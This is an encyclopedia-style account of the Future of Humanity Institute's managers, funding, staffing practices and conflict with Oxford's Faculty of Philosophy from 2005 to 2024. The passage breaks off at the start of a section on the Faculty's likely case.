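# Management of the Future of Humanity Institute below Nick Bostrom, 2005–2024

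## What the Institute was and who held its management posts

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields. Much of their work concerned existential risks, the ways humanity could die out early or lose its long-term potential. In the first years they wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to improve human abilities. Around 2011 they shifted toward artificial intelligence, the subject of Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. By the late 2010s they had separate teams for AI governance and biological risks.

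Bostrom tried to keep ordinary academic duties away from his researchers. Ough writes in the *Asterisk* magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that they did not have to teach and came under less and less pressure to publish in the usual journals. A small number of managers and administrators recruited staff, applied for grants, found desks and answered the university's emails. They appear far less often than the researchers in histories of FHI. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, quotes Bostrom's wish that he could convey their "heroic efforts" in the closing history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

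### FHI's place in Oxford

FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. His gift paid for a new cross-disciplinary school, the James Martin 21st Century School (later the Oxford Martin School). A small part of it went to FHI, enough to fund a few people for three years. On its launch web page, FHI described itself as part of the School, named Bostrom as director and said it would soon advertise "several academic and administrative vacancies".

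The School was a funder of FHI, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy for hiring and accounts. BEP (2006), the first newsletter of the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, called FHI a "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty". On a later website about catastrophic risk, FHI described itself as part of both the Faculty and the School.

When Anders Sandberg applied for a job in July 2005, Faculty staff interviewed him in the Faculty's Ryle Room. Sandberg recalls that academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and that FHI had to choose some researchers partly for output that those academics would recognise. Grants went into an account inside the Faculty, and at least once FHI had to wait for a small grant to arrive there after both the funder and the university had approved it. Oxford's pay scales applied to new hires. The university also charged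 for infrastructure, which Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put at £8,000 per researcher per year, on top of office rent.

Sources differ on when the School stopped funding FHI. According to the Oxford Martin School's project page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg records another £1.2 million from the School between 2012 and 2014. The two accounts are consistent if "direct" means FHI's core grant, because the later money came through a separate project, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Bostrom also directed that programme, and it shared FHI's offices, so Beckstead treated the two as one organisation. FHI's first manager with a firm start date began in the programme.

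A third neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, shared FHI's building, Littlegate House, in the early years. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it. The two were so closely connected that sources disagree about where Sandberg himself worked in 2006. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's staff page, *Anders Sandberg*, places him at the Uehiro Centre that year and at FHI only from 2007, while Ough has him at an FHI desk in January 2006. Administrators are less well documented than researchers, and some of them may have worked for more than one of these groups.

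### The posts and the people in them

Almost nothing is known about who administered FHI in its first six years. Sandberg's chapter on the early days names researchers and associates but no administrator. Heather Bradshaw-Martin reportedly helped to set FHI up, but neither that chapter nor Ough's article mentions her, and her title, dates and duties remain unconfirmed. The only evidence of an early administrative post is the *Contacts* page of FHI's catastrophic-risk website, which directed enquiries to an unnamed "James Martin Projects Officer". The page is undated but probably went up in 2008 or later, since the website's domain name dates from January 2008.

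Another possible name in the 2006 newsletter is Miriam Wood, who took registrations for a conference that October to launch FHI and the biosciences programme together. But she was the programme's contact, and nothing shows that she held a post at FHI. The programme had just appointed a deputy director, S. Matthew Liao, whose job included administration. There is no sign of an equivalent at FHI, which had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and may not have needed one. FHI's own reports on the period are the most likely places to find the missing names. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists three, covering November 2005 to July 2007, the year to September 2009, and 2008–2010.

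From September 2011 the record is better but still fragmentary. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates his own posts to the month. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) names that year's recruits. Other organisations posted short profiles of then-current or former FHI staff, including 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman* and three profiles titled *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, from the Centre for Science and Policy, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Mathematical Ecology Research Group. Most of the remaining information comes from Ough's interviews with former staff. None of the job titles below is based on a document from the Faculty.

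| Name | Title | Years | Duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | James Martin Projects Officer | Undated, probably 2008 or later | Enquiries about catastrophic-risk research | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Academic Project Manager, Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | September 2011 – April 2014 | Running the programme | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
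| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Senior Academic Manager, FHI and its research programmes ("deputy directorial role") | September 2013 – April 2015 | Much of the day-to-day running; strategy and development together with Bostrom | Ó hÉigeartaigh; Beckstead |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Academic Project Manager | Undated | Joint research with the reinsurance company Amlin; fundraising, recruitment and outreach | Centre for Science and Policy; Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
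| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Director of Research | Undated, after the post above | Coordinating research, recruitment and fundraising | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Mathematical Ecology Research Group |
| Niel Bowerman | Assistant Director | 2015–2017 | Operations, fundraising, presenting research to the media | Ough; 80,000 Hours |
| Carrick Flynn | Research Project Manager | Hired 2016, end date unknown | Work on AI strategy | Future of Humanity Institute |
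| Kathryn Mecrow | Administrative Officer | Hired 2016, end date unknown | Operations, no further detail | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Tanya Singh | Several senior operations posts, exact titles unknown; at times Bostrom's executive assistant | 2017 – June 2022 | Operations | Ough |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder of the Governance of AI Program, exact title unknown | From 2017; the programme left Oxford in 2021 | Building up research on how to govern AI | Sandberg |
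| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Leader of the Research Scholars Programme | 2018 – August 2021 | Two-year posts for early-career researchers | Sandberg; Ough |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's entries are the most precise, but they differ on when he held a "deputy directorial role." His list of positions uses the phrase only for the post he took up in September 2013, while his summary of achievements uses it for the whole period from 2011 to 2015. He may well have been doing the work before he had the title. There is little to check this against, because Timelines Wiki reports finding no annual or achievement report from FHI for 2011–2015. Beckstead's notes are the best contemporary evidence, though he was himself a research fellow at FHI, as he told his readers.

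According to the notes, by April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was moving from 30% to 80% of his time at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, with the rest for FHI. So he kept the senior title at FHI for another year while working there about one day a week, and for the last seven months of that period he was also CSER's executive director. Sources describe his FHI role differently. The Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as an "Academic Manager", and Sandberg remembers him as "our very capable administrator".

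He writes that he handed his responsibilities to a Director of Research and a Director of Operations, but he names neither. The Director of Research was very probably Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the only person whose profiles list that title. If so, he held the post by about the spring of 2015, though no source gives the date. Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, a profile from the foundation where he later worked, says he spent five years at FHI, first as "program manager" and later as Director of Research, but doesn't give the years. FHI's 2016 review lists him as an author of a policy paper but omits his job title.

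The Director of Operations is harder to identify. Niel Bowerman's arrival year and work match the post, but Ough and 80,000 Hours both call him assistant director. FHI may have renamed the post, or someone else may have held it first.

The sources differ on how senior Carrick Flynn's job was. The 2016 review lists him among the research recruits, and by the end of that year he had written a paper with Bostrom and Dafoe on governing the development of machine superintelligence and had set up a research group on the global politics of AI. In the tribute that Sandberg prints, Bostrom recalls "Carrick" arriving with a law degree from Yale and volunteering for the humblest office tasks. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on FHI, quotes Bostrom on an unnamed Yale law graduate, almost certainly Flynn, who came as an unpaid intern and eventually became "a low-level administrator".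 These accounts are consistent if the volunteering came first. They also suggest that FHI job titles were a poor guide to people's daily work.

### Authority over research and over operations

Bostrom kept control of FHI's research agenda. According to Beckstead's notes, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's main goals was to relieve Bostrom of management, meetings with funders and other directorial duties so that Bostrom could concentrate on overall strategy, research priorities and his own writing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also took part in medium- and long-term planning and chaired the steering committee of the Amlin project.

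Authority over researchers came mostly with particular projects. Snyder-Beattie oversaw a team of four as leader of the Amlin collaboration. His powers as Director of Research are less clear. The profiles say he coordinated research and developed programmes in areas such as biosecurity, but none says he could tell FHI's senior researchers what to work on. He was also a doctoral student in zoology from 2016 to 2019, probably during part of his time in the post. The heads of the later programmes had more control over their own teams. Sandberg writes that once FHI had more money, people could set up subgroups "with wide autonomy", and Dafoe's became the largest team in the Institute.

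Bowerman, Mecrow and Singh worked in operations, but operations staff at FHI could also take part in research or policy work. Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper on the record of past AI predictions. According to Sandberg, most of the really successful operations people joined in the discussions and helped write papers. In a tribute to his "core administrative team", Bostrom mentions Andrew, Carrick and Tanya. If Andrew is Snyder-Beattie, two of the three had "research" in their titles, which also suggests that the roles overlapped.

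No source gives anyone the title of executive director of FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh is easily mistaken for one because he was executive director of CSER while he still held his FHI post, Senior Academic Manager, which he described as "deputy directorial". Bowerman's assistant directorship is the closest post on the list. Ough reports that in FHI's last years the senior staff discussed letting Bostrom keep the direction of research and giving management to a chief executive. They never did it, but the proposal is some indirect evidence that no one already held such a post.

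After Singh left in June 2022, the only manager mentioned in accounts of FHI's last two years is a part-time administrator lent by the Faculty, whom Ough does not name. FHI's own staff pages are unlikely to identify anyone else, because Sandberg says FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022.

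## How the managers ran the Institute as it grew, 2005–2020

FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Most of that growth came after 2011. Headcounts for the years in between are rough, because some cover only employees and others include research associates, many of whom worked mainly elsewhere.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's expansion, 2011–2015

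In 2012 FHI had seven full-time researchers, its largest research team up to then. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave that figure for *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He said FHI's output had also risen, but that it had lacked the money to hire several talented people over the past year. He was also working overtime because FHI was short an administrator.

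By April 2014, according to Beckstead's notes, FHI had a budget of about £700,000 a year and paid 12 people: nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. The two managers had half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's to help them run an institute of 16 researchers, associates and regular collaborators. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that more operations staff would substantially raise everyone's output, including Bostrom's. FHI had recently found two very good candidates for project management but could hire only one.

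FHI's funding was also insecure. More than 80% of the budget came from two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, after drawing on its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. The two were probably Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, whom FHI was paying out of unassigned money in 2012.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his CV that he increased the full-time staff from 5 to 16 between 2011 and 2015 and more than doubled the annual budget. The counts for 2012 and 2014 fit that claim, but he supplied those too. Beckstead, who worked at FHI, would probably have noticed a large error. Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that from January 2013 he led successful bids worth over £6 million. Some of that money must have gone to Cambridge, where he was raising funds for CSER.

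### The Amlin collaboration and CSER

FHI's collaboration with the reinsurer Amlin was very probably one of the two projects that kept the institute going in 2014. It began in May 2013 and was to last three years, which matches the later of the two end dates. Amlin paid for three full-time researchers and a project leader, according to the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013). A Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence profile credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with establishing the collaboration.

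The researchers studied a weakness in the insurance market. Many insurers rely on the same few complex models to estimate losses from catastrophes. If a model is wrong, all the firms that use it can misjudge the same risk at once, and a single disaster could threaten the whole market. By 2015 the team had produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg believes the project was the Oxford philosophers' first collaboration with industry. He found the work useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed it to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

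Ó hÉigeartaigh's other large project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took him away from FHI. The philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn got the idea for the centre while talking in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, and the astronomer Martin Rees joined them as a co-founder, according to the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021). All three had other full-time jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the work of setting up the centre. He looked for grants, built a network of advisers and later recruited the research team.

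In April 2014 CSER still had no research programme. The European Research Council had narrowly turned down a large proposal, and CSER was relying on £60,000 from Tallinn, part of which paid for Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. Another £24,000 allowed him to move to Cambridge, so FHI gave up most of its senior manager's time when it was already short of managers. FHI got some benefit in return, since by 2015 he held a £1 million grant for a joint Cambridge–Oxford centre on AI policy, and in 2016 FHI hired the policy researcher Miles Brundage to work for that centre.

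### Funding and staff after 2014

Sandberg says that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. According to 80,000 Hours, Bowerman's work on operations, fundraising and the media helped raise an extra £3 million and roughly double FHI's size. The profile doesn't list the grants, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to him and how much to the book.

In 2016 FHI grew by a third to about 24 people, including research associates, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges. In its review of that year, FHI also credited a "greater focus on our operations side" with making the organisation run more smoothly.

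Sandberg lists the main sources of money in his history:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, core grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
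| Future of Life Institute, grants to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Sandberg divides the funding for 2005–2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Those items add up to between £4.2 million and £4.4 million, depending on whether the £225,000 supplement is already part of the £760,000. The two grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, total £14.9 million, about three and a half times as much. The real increase was smaller, because Sandberg's split leaves out the Future of Life Institute and European Research Council grants and any EU money for FHI's early project on human enhancement.

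The 2017 grant was mainly meant to make FHI more secure. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI was spending about £1 million a year, mostly from unpredictable academic grants. It planned to put £1 million of the new money into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With larger reserves, managers could make job offers without waiting for a grant decision and keep people on between grants.

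The 2018 award was much larger, at up to £13.3 million. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start, and the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes the further funds as "contingent on hiring", so FHI could get the full amount only if its managers recruited enough people. A large part of the money went unspent because of the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the later freeze.

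Beckstead, who investigated both grants for Open Philanthropy, knew the institute well but wasn't a detached judge of it. Even so, Open Philanthropy wrote on its 2017 page that FHI's junior researchers got little attention from a senior supervisor and relatively limited guidance from Bostrom, whose own work was already funded. It accepted that this was a deliberate choice, but thought extra money might bring diminishing returns as a result.

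### Programmes with their own heads

FHI started two programmes in 2017 and 2018 that partly addressed this problem, since each had a leader other than Bostrom. The Governance of AI Program (GovAI) grew out of the group on the global politics of AI that Flynn and Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, had set up in 2016. By the end of that year the group had 11 research members and more than 30 volunteers, while FHI itself had only about 24 people. Dafoe came to Oxford in 2017 to set up GovAI.

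FHI started the Research Scholars Programme to address a hiring problem. Sandberg recalls that FHI's vacancies attracted plenty of applicants, but many were too focused on narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their work with other people's. Cotton-Barratt's programme gave scholars time to develop broader interests. In the same year, FHI started a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students, which used the new grant to fully fund up to eight of them.

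The programme heads drew much of their authority from funding. Open Philanthropy's separate page on the 2018 award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists the award's largest parts as Cotton-Barratt's programme, biosecurity research and GovAI. The two heads could therefore recruit for programmes that the main funder had specifically chosen to support. They still depended on FHI's operations staff and the Faculty to get anyone hired.

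### Meetings, paperwork and contracts

Sandberg writes that within FHI "structure, process, plans, and hierarchy were given minimal weight". FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally. Staff rarely interrupted Bostrom. Singh told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years, although she was his executive assistant for part of that time.

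The managers tried to keep paperwork away from researchers, but for a long time they couldn't afford to spare them all of it. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, a researcher who was almost certainly Armstrong complained about how much time and energy even small grant applications took. With more money, he said, FHI could free its staff from writing applications and from following funders' requirements too closely. In 2014 only Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy later gave the others more freedom.

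FHI usually hired people for two or three years. According to Sandberg, the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He estimates that FHI offered "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired an extension of their first contract. He also thinks the system favoured people who loved the work over "careerists".

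Some readers objected to this when Sandberg's history appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in how to do the most good. The philosopher Richard Chappell accepted short contracts as a way to try out junior researchers, but pointed out that they also deter mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. He argued that such people could contribute a lot, and that refusing to take that risk doesn't make them careerists. Another commenter worried about the effect on mental health and suggested that a future institute should operate outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

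Chappell's objection is a good one, and FHI probably did lose some experienced people this way. Some of them might also have provided the supervision that Open Philanthropy found lacking. But before 2017 FHI could hardly have offered longer contracts. In 2014 it had no guaranteed grant income beyond April 2016, and it lacked the money to keep some of its existing researchers. After 2017, short contracts were more of a choice.

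### The cost to operations staff

The lack of formal structure put a heavy load on the administrative staff. Ough describes them as bright young people who could have earned far more in business or taken prestigious research jobs. Sandberg wanted operations staff to be curious and to understand what the research was for. At the busiest point, October 2019, they were squeezing desks into every space in Littlegate House, and he calls it "a miracle" that they kept things on track as well as they did.

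Some of the managers worked extreme hours. In his tribute to the administrators, Bostrom recalls Singh "putting in literal 21 or 22 hour workdays (!)" for weeks. He also recalls "Andrew", who may be Snyder-Beattie, clearing his inbox at weekends in timed bursts. Flynn wrote in the forum discussion that the figure for Singh's days sounded like an exaggeration but wasn't. Ough says only that Singh "sometimes" worked 22 hours and places this in FHI's last years, after the freeze had begun, so her longest days may mostly date from then.

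Bostrom offered the story as praise, but Flynn had mixed feelings about it. He was deeply grateful to the operations staff and thought they had kept FHI alive long enough for its ideas to spread. But he wrote that their sacrifices had "terrible consequences" for their health, their family lives and in some cases their careers, and he didn't want admiration for them to encourage others to do the same. He called Singh a hero, with "foolishly self-sacrificing?" in brackets. He blamed the university for the workload, citing a small grant that took him 308 emails to get into FHI's account.

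Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical of FHI itself. In a reply to Flynn, he described a well-meant habit of praising people for working "stupidly hard/long" when FHI should have been fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation". This was one of his reasons for leaving. He accepted that the problem might have been impossible to solve later, once relations with the Faculty had broken down, but was certain it could have been solved in his time. He also said the Faculty was only partly to blame for the administrative load.

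The evidence from his own years mostly supports him. He was doing a missing administrator's work in 2012, eight years before the freeze, and FHI was still short of operations staff in 2014, partly because it couldn't afford the second project manager it wanted. Lack of money was a much weaker excuse by 2018, though FHI still needed the Faculty's help to hire anyone.

Sandberg quotes an unnamed former member who thinks that FHI's success had little to do with its organisation and depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. Sandberg agrees that the people and the topics mattered most. But he thinks that an informal structure stops working once an organisation reaches a certain size, and that managers must gradually replace it without creating a rigid bureaucracy or failing to delegate. In his opinion, "we somewhat failed" to manage this change.

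## Three accounts of the conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy

Almost everything known about FHI's conflict with the Faculty comes from people who worked at FHI, and they disagree about its cause. Some blame the Faculty's bureaucracy, others Bostrom's management, and others think the two bodies had become too different to share an administration. Several people hold more than one of these views. Sandberg, for example, writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and also lists the relationship with the Faculty among FHI's own failures.

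### The Faculty's bureaucracy

Flynn gave the bluntest version of this account in the forum discussion of Sandberg's history: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He described a years-long struggle.

His best-known evidence is a case involving a small grant. After the funder and the university had both approved it, he needed 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI staff began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work. At three minutes per email, one Oxford is about 15 hours.

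Flynn doesn't say how much the grant was worth or what the emails were about. He joined FHI in 2016 and worked there for about three and a half years, so the episode very probably happened before the freeze. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that FHI often made extra work for itself by ignoring the Faculty's procedures. That may explain some of the emails but is unlikely to explain most of them, because the only step left was the payment into FHI's account.

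Hiring was another grievance. Sandberg says that senior hires whose discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". The rules also favoured people with conventional academic careers, such as postdocs from elite universities. According to Sandberg, this sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) reports a former team member's claim that FHI once lost a recruit because the Faculty was slow. Bostrom attributed the problem to "a very different cultural mindset". He thought the Faculty expected to hire a specialist in ancient philosophy and replace that person with another 40 years later, while FHI wanted to be able to change its research topics.

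FHI did appoint some senior people from other fields, such as Drexler, an engineer, and Dafoe, a political scientist, and it came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Faculty also had an understandable reason for caution, since its members would have found it hard to judge candidates from other disciplines. But that difficulty would not excuse delays after the Faculty had agreed to hire someone.

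The most serious complaint concerns the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave. Sandberg writes that it provided tailored analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to add medium-range global forecasts, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

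Kulveit found this frustrating, but he didn't accuse the Faculty of hostility. He told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a fast-moving crisis, and he worried that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied. His case is good evidence that Oxford was a poor base for urgent work, but weaker evidence against the Faculty in particular, since Ough attributes the obstacle to the university.

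Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new Faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, and Ough mentions no decision of his that would explain the change. Open Philanthropy's second award, then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, also came that year, so any chair would have faced much more FHI business than before. Bostrom wouldn't discuss individuals, but he complained of new rules and procedures meant to "throw sand into the gears". He now wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

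Critics of this account often point to the Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford institute that dealt with the same Faculty. In 2023, while FHI was still under the freeze, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the other institute could hire and run events. So the Faculty could work with an unusual research group, at least for a time. But the comparison is imperfect because the Global Priorities Institute did more conventional academic work and probably asked for fewer exceptions. It closed at the end of July 2025, and it is unclear whether the Faculty was involved.

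### FHI's own management

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom's handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of FHI's end. In the forum discussion he called it "garden variety incompetence", a phrase he took from the commenter he was answering. He later said he would have worded it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim. He also thought Oxford had behaved very badly at times, but much as one would expect of a huge and very old university, and that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from its reputation.

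Ó hÉigeartaigh's main example dates from 2011. When he arrived, FHI staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans. It turned out that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, as long as it sometimes followed a procedure it had been skipping or told someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had caused the administrator a lot of extra work. Once the meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

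Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, and the administrator's version is missing. FHI was also much smaller then, and he suspects that by its later years there was too much resentment on both sides for this approach to work. But Flynn, who puts more of the blame on Oxford, credits him with careful, difficult work on the relationship that helped keep FHI alive. Flynn later had to do the same work, and compared it to being "between a belt grinder and another bigger belt grinder", which suggests he felt pressure from FHI as well as the Faculty.

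Ó hÉigeartaigh was also able to say no to Bostrom. In 2023 he recalled regularly stopping ideas he thought foolish or needlessly annoying to the university, although he found this stressful. He had the impression that later managers had less success, but knew few of the details. He suggested that FHI could appoint a second director with real authority.

Cotton-Barratt made related criticisms while FHI still existed, in a letter he wrote to Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021. He shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had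 harmed the institute.

The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", blamed a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". His remarks address the leak, and Ough reports no reply from him to the criticisms themselves. The estimate of a year is hard to check because the freeze had already begun. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done a great job of building FHI and that he had written the letter to help it improve. Cotton-Barratt's criticisms carry some weight because he made them more than two years before the closure, when he had no need to explain why FHI had failed.

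In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document, and many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. The FHI veteran who described the document to Ough implied that little came of it. At some point FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was not well received.

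The harshest claim about Bostrom's management comes from an anonymous Effective Altruism Forum post in early 2023, when the university was investigating him over an old email. The writer alleged that Bostrom had gone through five to ten administrators in the past decade because of "persistent micromanagement", and called on him to step down as director. The post doesn't name the administrators or give a source for the figure.

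The number is plausible. At least five named managers left during that decade: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie, Bowerman, Flynn and Singh. Mecrow may be a sixth, and FHI had other administrators whose names are unknown. But this turnover is fairly normal for an institute with such short contracts. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he took the job at CSER somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement, and that he disliked FHI's habit of praising overwork. Singh stayed for five years and hardly ever knocked on Bostrom's door, which doesn't sound like close supervision, though he may have supervised her in other ways. No source gives micromanagement as the reason any of them left.

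There is better evidence that Bostrom found it hard to leave details to others. Cotton-Barratt's complaint about delegation supports this, and Ó hÉigeartaigh remembers Bostrom as pedantic and stubborn about many small things, from expensive cups to fonts. Former staff who replied to the anonymous post had mixed views. One, who had spent two years at FHI, said that nobody they knew thought Bostrom added value as a manager, but then conceded that this might be too strong. A research scholar from 2018 to 2020 said that FHI's operational problems were obvious to everyone, but had never heard anyone there say that Bostrom should step down.

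### Stubbornness and independence

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar with a low opinion of much of FHI's research, told Ough that stubbornness can be good in a philosopher, but she thought it was bad in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the 2024 forum discussion that the same stubbornness had protected FHI's research. He had seen other organisations in similar positions give in to pressure and lose their intellectual value. Bostrom had refused to compromise, and Habryka couldn't think of a comparable institute that had stayed independent for as long. He accepted that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes with the university, but thought that this kind of conflict forces people into visible errors.

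In 2023, Habryka wrote that letting FHI grow so large was probably a mistake, because Bostrom was not especially strong at some of the skills needed to run a big institute, such as handling university politics.

Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom had often been right to defend FHI's independence, even when this caused friction with the Faculty. But he thought Habryka was treating three separate things as one: intellectual integrity, following the host's administrative procedures, and keeping good relations with its officials. In his experience, most of FHI's fights over procedure had little or nothing to do with its ideas. He advised, "Pick your battles." He thought an institute with unusual research should try to be easy to deal with in other ways, so that it has goodwill left when something important is at stake.

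Habryka then spoke privately to other people from FHI and became more sympathetic to the view that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had hurt both sides. He still thought the university had done some unreasonable things.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is clearly right about things like travel forms and email accounts, which don't affect anyone's ideas. Hiring is a harder case, because the outside academics on FHI's appointment panels could influence what it studied. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's own years at FHI suggest that it could have good relations with the Faculty and keep its intellectual independence. He believes he partly repaired those relations between 2011 and 2015, at least for a while. Bostrom finished *Superintelligence* in the same period.

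### A mismatch in size and aims

Bowerman explained the conflict without blaming either side much. He told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

The difference was smaller in the early years, when FHI's researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in funding and fit in at Oxford. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, according to Sandberg. Later funders, above all Open Philanthropy, asked for much less of this, so FHI had less reason to produce the kind of work the Faculty valued.

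FHI's size made things worse. Ough writes that it became larger than the body that housed it and attracted more money and attention. He doesn't say how he measured its size. An academic from another department told him that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Another of his sources, a former FHI member, wondered whether some of the philosophers were jealous. Neither remark is strong evidence of what the Faculty's members thought.

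In his 2024 blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly over centuries and full of small holes where colourful fish can hide. FHI was one of these fish but "grew too big for its hole", so it had to either remain exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. Bostrom had used a similar image in a 2018 poem, printed in Sandberg's history, in which Oxford's inefficiency leaves hiding places where "fragile weeds" can bloom. After Open Philanthropy's award in 2018, FHI could no longer expect to go unnoticed.

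Sandberg thinks a growing organisation has to change its relationships with its neighbours as well as its internal structure, and that FHI failed to do so. In his history, he writes that FHI didn't put enough effort into university politics and social ties to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. Its staff made several serious mistakes because they misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He recommends finding friendly insiders who can explain each side to the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings had served much the same purpose when FHI was smaller.

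One reader of Sandberg's history asked why FHI needed to manage the relationship at all, given that it brought Oxford money and prestige. Cotton-Barratt replied that FHI had at first relied on Oxford's prestige and would later give back more than it had taken. The Faculty's administrators had to deal with FHI's contracts and grants straight away, but if he is right, much of the prestige would come later and go to the university as a whole.

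### The Faculty's likely case

The Faculty has not published its own account. The account below is reconstructed from breaches that Ough and former FHI staff have described, and nobody at the Faculty has confirmed it.

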